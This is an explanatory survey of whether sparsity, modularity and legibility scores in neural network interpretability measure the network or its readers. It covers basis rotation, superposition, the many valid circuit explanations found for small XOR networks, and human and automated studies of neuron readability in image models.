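# Do sparsity, modularity and legibility scores measure a neural network or how easily people understand it?

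## What the scores measure and how they can be tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, so even the people who build a network cannot tell from its design how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. It has no agreed test for a good explanation, and researchers often rely on scores instead. Sparsity scores measure how many of a network's parts are zero or inactive, modularity scores measure how cleanly the parts fall into groups, and legibility scores measure how well a person or a language model can describe a part's behaviour.

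A network may score well because its computation has few and separate parts. It may also score well because of who is reading it, or because of the coordinates someone chose to describe its state. Researchers tend to treat a high score as a fact about the network, but that inference can be wrong.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the network's input. A layer's state on a given input is the list, or vector, of its neurons'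 activations.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. A neuron therefore has an input side (what makes it active) and an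 output side (what it adds), and a good description of one may miss the other.

### Three families of score

Sparsity scores measure how many of a network's weights or activations are zero. Weight sparsity is the share of connection weights that are exactly zero, so a layer in which 900 of 1,000 weights are zero is 90% sparse. Activation sparsity is measured on a single input, usually by L0, the number of active units. If 12 of 4,000 neurons are active on a sentence, L0 is 12. In many recent language models, the activation function almost never returns an exact zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off below which a neuron counts as off. Researchers also use L0 to count the active features, or latents, in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

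Modularity scores are either structural or functional. Clusterability, the structural kind, treats neurons as points and weights as links, and measures how well the resulting graph splits into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Twenty neurons in two groups of ten, with hardly any weight between the groups, would score very well. Functional modularity means that separate parts carry out separate functions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) takes its standard for this from neuroscience, double dissociation: damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. The twenty neurons could fail that test if each group carried out half of each function.

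Legibility is how readily a person, or a language model standing in for one, can describe what a part of the network does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) describes a language-model neuron that is active on French text. To compute an auto-interpretability score for it, a researcher would give a second language model the description "active on French text", ask it to predict where the neuron is active in new passages, and compare the predictions with the real activations. Another neuron in the paper is active on six unrelated phrases, so a short description would predict much less of its activity.

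### Network, observer or tool

Only some of these scores depend on the network alone. Anyone who counts the zeros in a stored set of weights gets the same answer, so weight sparsity is a property of the network, at least as stored. Legibility depends on both the network and the observer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts how proteins fold, which may represent some important chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. A legibility score would not reflect that structure, even though the network represents it. The L0 of a sparse autoencoder also depends on a tool, since a researcher who trains a different dictionary on the same layer can get a different count.

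*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a formal version of the same point. An interpretability task has three ingredients: a distribution μ of questions about the network (for example, what the output would be if a certain activation were zero), a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer lies from the network's. The error of an explanation e is then

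L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

Once a researcher fixes the three ingredients, finding the explanation with the lowest error is an objective problem, but there may not be a single best explanation. Whether there is one depends on both the task and the network, and according to this account, the most common tasks in the field don't have a single best explanation.

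The worry that "interpretability" names several things is older than most of these scores. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may tell a user something helpful without revealing the mechanism. One form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means that each part has an intuitive meaning. Sparsity scores mostly appeal to simulatability and legibility scores to decomposability, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other. It might have only a few active units but none that anyone can name, or a million active units that are all easy to name. Lipton also doubted that any class of model is inherently interpretable, since nobody can follow a large enough decision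 tree.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) treat sparsity as a proxy for what people can understand. It is inexpensive to measure because it needs no human subjects, but they consider it appropriate mainly after experiments on people have shown that it tracks their understanding. One experiment they suggest is forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

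Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, seem to want the opposite. They want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They distinguish this from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, even though the highlights, being random, would not reflect the model's reasoning.

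The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Finding out whether sparse networks are easier to read requires testing readers, while finding out whether a sparse description matches the computation requires testing the network, however satisfied readers are with the description. The auto-interpretability score depends partly on the network. It compares a description with real activations, so a fluent but wrong description scores lower, and to that extent it measures more than plausibility. But it covers only when a unit is active, not how it affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the token "John" to a model's output in two unrelated settings: a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description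 of when that neuron is active does not mention John.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since anything simpler than the model loses information. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs, and that seems the right standard for the scores too.

### The same computation in other coordinates

A basis is the set of directions used to describe a layer's activations. The neurons form one of many possible bases, and switching to another can change a score without changing the computation.

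In a simple example, a layer of two units has activation (1, 0) on some input. One unit is active, so L0 is 1. The next layer has a single neuron with weights (2, 0). Half its weights are zero, and its input sum is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the activation to (0.71, 0.71), so L0 rises to 2. The weights become (1.41, 1.41), so none are zero. The input sum is 1.41 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71, which is still 2 apart from rounding. In general, if x is the activation, W the next layer's weights and R the rotation, replacing x by Rx and W by WR⁻¹ gives WR⁻¹Rx = Wx, so nothing downstream changes. Yet in this example both sparsity scores get worse. In a larger network, clusterability would get worse too, because the rotation adds links where there were none.

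An element-wise activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because rotating first changes the result, the neuron axes are part of what the network computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align features (properties of the input that the network represents) with single neurons, though they stress that this often does not happen.

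The residual stream has no activation function of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. Rotating the stream and all those matrices to match therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual-stream coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. Because a rotation can change how many coordinates are active, that number means little by itself.

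In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a transformer with 200 million parameters. They found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They then trained a version whose normalisation step has no preferred axes and found the same extreme values. When they rotated this whole trained model at random, its prediction error hardly changed. They suspect that the extreme values come from Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time, but they do not consider the question settled. So an axis can stand out clearly in the data and still be a by-product of training that the model's behaviour does not depend on.

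### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even where the axes are special, a neuron may have no single meaning. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example, repeated in Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on the observer, because somebody has to decide what counts as one concept, and responses that look unrelated may share a regularity.

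One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap makes features interfere with each other, but this seldom happens when each feature is rarely present.

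Polysemanticity does not imply superposition. If the two units in the rotation example each stood for a different feature at first, each responds to both after the rotation, but there are still only two features in two dimensions. Researchers disagree about whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of real networks. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and blames problems in that network's architecture and weak tools for looking inside it.

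### Four tests

A null comparison computes the same score on a network without learned structure, such as one with random or shuffled weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used an early form of this comparison on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction. They randomised a model's weights, all together or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. The dead salmon in the title of the 2025 paper comes from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people and a standard analysis of the scans produced "significant" brain activity. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights still had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

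If a random network scores as well as the trained one, the score doesn't depend on anything learned, so it can't be evidence of learned structure. The trained network may still have that structure, but this score doesn't detect it. If the trained network scores higher, training has produced something the score detects, though the network may not use it. The result also depends on which random network is used for comparison. Fresh random weights test whether training affects the score at all. Shuffling the trained weights, including the zeros, tests whether their arrangement affects it, because the values and the number of zeros stay the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the data, and that two methods the test was supposed to tell apart both passed on tasks built for the purpose.

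Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit to produce its output. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks how the output changes. Ablation also defines a circuit, which is a small set of units and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates everything else. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while ablating the circuit and keeping the rest tests whether it is necessary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) reports both tests.

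If ablating a unit has a large effect, the output depends on that unit. A small effect is harder to interpret, because networks contain redundant pathways. Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations and both are 1. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Redundancy also means that several circuits can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, so a circuit that passes a sufficiency test may be only one of many explanations.

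The control for retraining applies when researchers have altered a network to improve its score. Researchers who prune a network, setting most of its weights to zero, usually train it further to recover the lost accuracy, and this training also changes the network. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) therefore compares pruned image models with a dense model that received the same extra training but no pruning. Any difference that remains between them is due to the pruning. Without this control, a study would credit the effects of the extra training to sparsity.

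The last test is whether the score stays stable when the basis is rotated, the threshold is moved or the unit of counting is changed. A finding that holds only near one threshold mostly reflects the choice of threshold. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah defined an extreme value as one above 6 in size, confirmed that a wide range of other thresholds gave similar results, and then added a measure that needs no threshold.

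Instability under rotation means different things in different layers. The architecture doesn't favor any particular axes in the residual stream, so a score that collapses after a rotation there was describing the coordinates. In an MLP layer, the activation function fixes the axes, so a collapse can be a good sign. If the neurons score well and random directions through the same activations score badly, the neurons have some property that arbitrary axes lack.

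## A tiny network with many correct explanations

People who reverse-engineer a neural network to learn how it works usually assume that there is one answer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They borrow a term from statistics and call a way of explaining networks "identifiable" if only one explanation meets a fixed set of standards.

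Having several explanations for one network is not always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that choosing a different level of abstraction gives a different interpretation. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the type of explanation. They call two explanations incompatible only if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

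### Two ways to search

The paper's main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation must identify the logic gates the network combines to get XOR and the neurons that compute them.

A circuit-first search finds a sub-network before interpreting what it computes. Méloux and colleagues took every sub-network in turn, deleted the rest of the network and ran what remained on the XOR data. They kept only the circuits whose output matched the full network's on every input. Then they went through each circuit layer by layer and looked for a logic gate to match each neuron. A gate matches if some cut-off separates the neuron's activations that stand for 0 from those that stand for 1, and if translating the neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the gate always gives the same result as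 translating the neuron's own activation.

An algorithm-first search starts with a formula, such as "A or B, but not both A and B", and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test the chosen neurons, the researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites those neurons with their activations from another input, and compares the network's output with the formula's output after the same swap. The share of swaps in which the two outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy, and Méloux and colleagues accepted only a perfect score.

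Both searches found far more than one explanation. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with zero error and an average of 535.8 ways to assign gates to each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 XOR formulas that would fit in a network of this depth. They found both in the network and counted 159 ways to place them. These totals leave out trivial variants, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, and the circuit-first total also leaves out any explanation that spreads one gate over several neurons.

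*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that exhaustive searches of this kind find incompatible explanations even in random networks. These criteria therefore do poorly on a null comparison.

### One network, two readings

A network with only two hidden neurons, simpler than the one in the paper, is enough to show how this can happen. Let s be the sum of the two inputs, and let

h₁ = ReLU(3 − 2s), h₂ = ReLU(2s − 1), output = 3 − h₁ − h₂.

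| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The network computes XOR exactly. To read its neurons as logic gates, a reader has to decide which activations count as "on". With a cut-off of 0.5, h₁ is on unless both inputs are 1 (NAND), h₂ is on if at least one input is 1 (OR), and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. With a cut-off of 2, h₁ is on only if both inputs are 0 (NOR), h₂ is on only if both are 1 (AND), and the output is 1 when both neurons are off.

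Both readings meet the circuit-first criteria. Yet when exactly one input is 1, both neurons are on under the low cut-off and off under the high one. The two formulas are logically equivalent, since NOR is the negation of OR and AND is the negation of NAND, but the neuron that registers whether any input is on is h₂ in one reading and h₁ in the other. Méloux and colleagues report the same kind of ambiguity in a trained network, where one neuron can be read as NAND or NOR depending on the cut-off.

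In the two-neuron network, an intervention can decide between the two cut-offs. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0 but overwrite h₁ with 0, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, which counts as 1 if every output above one half does. Under the low cut-off, NAND and OR are now both off, so the predicted output is 0. Under the high cut-off, NOR and AND are both off, so the predicted output is 1, which is correct. The high cut-off also predicts the correct output for every other swap of a single neuron.

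Interventions did not settle the matter in the trained XOR network. Both candidate formulas passed every swap, each at several locations.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Some of this growth is unsurprising, since larger networks contain more sub-networks. The rarity of unique explanations is more informative, since no network had exactly one circuit interpretation and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first mapping.

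Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates learned at once rose to four, then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because learning more tasks leaves a network with less spare capacity. Language models have many more neurons than these networks but also many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger in them.

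Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large network, but researchers can still look for counterexamples. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so the result is only modest evidence about large networks.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from the language model GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something rather than the person giving it. A search that penalized reusing connections found two circuits that both scored 100%. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared 96. A circuit with only three connections scored 86.7% by itself, yet removing any one of those three from the full model lowered its score by at most 0.2 percentage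 points.

However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect a difference.

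So a count of circuits can overstate how much the explanations disagree. This concern applies more to the XOR network's 85 circuits than to the hundreds of interpretations of each circuit, since many of those interpretations assign different gates to the same neurons.

Uniqueness may also vary from one input to the next. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small language models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first step alone, which often changed the answer (here from "Paris" to "France"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where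 the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

When many explanations pass, researchers can add simplicity as a further criterion and keep the smallest circuit or the shortest description. That choice is informative about the network only if there is some reason to expect simple explanations to be the true ones.

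Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that there is. They count simplicity among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, in science generally and here too. Part of their case concerns networks in particular: a model that learns to generalise develops internal structures that compress information about the world, and a good explanation should uncover them. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as sitting at a local maximum of

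log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k measures its complexity. Any small edit then either fits the data worse or adds more complexity than it earns. An explanation with idle parts fails, because deleting one makes it simpler at no cost.

But k could be several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a circuit of two neurons has fewer entities than a circuit of five, but its description is longer if each of the two takes a paragraph to describe and each of the five takes a word. Sparsity is a count of entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for interpretability as an open question.

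Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, include simplicity in their definition of a mechanism. They split a network's weights into components and define its mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest total description of the network's behaviour on each data point. This makes the shortest description correct by definition, but someone still has to decide what it should describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which also decomposes weights, acknowledges that a short description of the weights used on an input is not the same as a short description of the computation. It calls its simplicity terms proxies and gives no reason to think they are the best ones.

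The opposing view is that simplicity mainly helps the reader. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so a short explanation is useful no matter how complicated the network is. Méloux and colleagues attribute the expectation that there is a single explanation partly to a psychological need for closure. People would have these limits and preferences even if every network were full of redundant pathways.

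*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also constructs a case in which the smallest circuit is wrong. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the same binary input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the correct output, so there are two smallest circuits. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so these circuits are equally simple by any measure. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the larger circuit, which contains both neurons, passes both tests.

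Some limit on complexity is still unavoidable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Simplicity therefore does more than break ties, because the algorithm-first test would exclude nothing without it.

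An older dispute suggests how simplicity could be evidence about the network. Two teams had published contradictory explanations of networks trained on group operations (a family that includes addition on a clock face). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) showed that both had missed much of the internal structure, and proposed a more complete explanation that unified them. It then tested this explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network with as little computation as possible. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the explanation. Brevity matters in this test, but the short proof must also establish a true guarantee about the network, which would be hard to do with an explanation that was merely convenient.

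### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view that an explanation that isn't unique may still be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They cite a debate about a method for locating variables inside a network. Critics said that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered that its explanations still allowed prediction and control.

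This reply is reasonable, but anyone who gives it must specify which predictions matter. The two readings of the two-neuron network agree on every input but make different predictions when someone overwrites a neuron, so anyone who wants to edit that network needs the reading with the high cut-off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than one chosen arbitrarily.

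For those who think understanding requires a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as checking each explanation against several criteria together. Selecting for accuracy and small size was not enough, since many incompatible circuits remained in their networks. Chen and colleagues tried a stricter standard on GPT-2, using a method that learns which connections to remove. When they required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, instead of only choosing the right name, the overlap between the two least similar circuits rose from 6% to 34%. They discount this increase because the additional shared connections may serve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task.

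## People asked to read the neurons of image networks

Networks that recognise photographs are far too large for the exhaustive searches that work on XOR. Researchers have often asked the narrower question of whether an individual neuron responds to something a person can recognise. Most of the networks they study are convolutional, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit.

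### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this question into a score. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked down to the pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions of every image where it rises above that level. They then compared those regions with each labelled concept:

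IoU = (pixels in both the marked regions and the concept) ÷ (pixels in either),

with both counts summed over the images. A unit is a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

The threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and the two overlap by 10. The score is 10 ÷ 240, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a "lamp detector" even though 90 of its 100 pixels show something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the score is safer for comparing networks than for describing any one unit.

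Network Dissection also tested whether people agreed with its automatic labels. Raters saw the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a label written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden scores badly even if people find it obvious, so the score depends on Broden's list of concepts as well as on the network.

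### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had found no difference, which would imply that people can find a nameable concept in almost any direction, and that we learn little about neurons from how legible they are. The team took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, applied a random rotation (the 256-dimensional version of the 45-degree turn described earlier), and computed the score again. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

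As in the two-unit example, the rotated layer is exactly as useful as the original, so the score can't measure how much a layer represents or how well it supports the task. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a separate quality, which a layer can lack and still be useful.

The result still reflects something about the network, because training had aligned the neuron axes with nameable things much better than chance would. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also reports that the units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary basis. But after a full rotation the count was still about a fifth of its original size, so a lenient threshold and a long list of concepts probably produce some matches in any direction.

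AlexNet also had significantly fewer detectors when trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, although it classified scenes slightly more accurately (50.5% against about 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. Two networks can therefore be almost equally good at a task but differ a lot in how legible their neurons are.

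None of this tests whether the network uses the concepts. A unit could match lamps perfectly and have no influence on the output.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested influence directly. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest),

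where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit active only on cats scores 1. They then ablated each unit and recorded how much worse the network performed.

Ablating selective units generally did no more damage than ablating unselective ones, which suggests that the networks did not depend on them more. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ablating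 selective units again did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

They also found that batch normalisation reduced selectivity and made networks more robust to the loss of units. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

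This is a test of the network's computation, and class selectivity largely failed it. That doesn't show that legible units in general are unimportant. A unit that detects stripes is easy to describe but has low class selectivity if many classes have stripes, and Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for such features. Ablating one unit at a time also understates the importance of any unit that has a backup.

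The two teams' results conflict on whether object detectors are useful to a network. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more detectors did better when their last-layer activations were reused to recognise human actions, which suggests that detectors are useful. Morcos and colleagues replied that these networks also differed in depth and total number of units. A bigger network would have more detectors even if the proportion stayed the same, so the correlation may only reflect size.

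### Nine networks and 130,000 answers

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a task that, unlike Network Dissection, doesn't need a list of concepts. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new images better matches the strongly activating set. A unit's score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

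They ran this task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, which had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

With real photographs as the examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet. The larger networks did not score higher, although there were reasons to expect them to. A network with more units has less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. Synthetic images, which an optimiser generates to activate a unit as much as possible, helped people less than photographs did in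 every network where both were available.

The 80% also depends on an easy version of the task, in which the two new images come from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme images. At the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped steeply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to guessing. Units that were easy to read at the extremes did not reliably stay easy, so people had learned what activates a unit most, which is a small part of what it does. The harder task would have been unfair if the milder images belonged to a separate mode of the unit's behaviour, but when the researchers checked, the activations they plotted had a single peak that tapered off smoothly.

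Zimmermann and colleagues used the same data to test activation sparsity, and they conclude that it does not meaningfully predict how readable a unit is. Rarely active units might have been easier to recognise if they responded to something specific. The study compared each unit's readability with the average share of its activation map that was inactive, and then with the share of images on which the whole map was inactive. Correlations for individual networks ran from −0.13 to 0.31 on the first measure and from −0.10 to 0.40 on the second. A few of the positive correlations are probably real, but even 0.40 would account for only 16% of the variation in readability between units.

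Like the auto-interpretability score, this one depends on a unit's real activations but not on how the unit affects the output. Participants also didn't have to name what they saw, so someone who noticed only that all the images on one side were greenish could choose correctly every time.

### Replacing the readers with a program

If the task mostly requires judging which images look alike, a program might be able to do it. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tried this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), using a measure of image similarity computed from another network. The measure matched human choices moderately well in the early layers of one network but not in the later ones. They then scored both neurons and directions by how closely the images that most activate each one resemble each other. Directions found by a clustering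 algorithm scored higher than neurons.

This is compatible with the rotation experiment, because random directions can be much worse than neurons while some carefully chosen ones are better. However, the clustering algorithm groups images that produce similar activations, and such images often look alike, so a score based on visual similarity may be biased towards the directions the algorithm finds.

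Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a more accurate substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers tuned to match human judgements of which images look alike. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples E. Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating new images, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the two sets of examples. The probability of a correct choice is then

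p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]}),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first square bracket is how much better the right answer fits the strongly activating examples than the weak ones, and the second is the same quantity for the wrong answer. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and it is the only number the researchers fitted, using 5% of the units that people had already scored. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 versions of the task.

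The program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. The human scores for single units are noisy, with only about 30 answers per unit, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. As a harder test, they also made predictions in advance. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they took units that people had not yet scored, picked the 42 with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and ran the task with 236 new participants. People did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

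This is good evidence that the program can replace people on this task, but not evidence about the network's computation, because the program models the reader.

They used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The original nine networks had been too few to show this.

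They also followed a ResNet-50 through training, using its random initial weights as a baseline. The untrained network already scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so some of any network's score doesn't depend on what it has learned, presumably because even random weights respond similarly to images that look alike. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, so it also reflects some effect of training. For the rest of training, the score slowly fell while accuracy rose, which means the network became slightly harder to read as it got better at its task.

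### Networks that see more as people do

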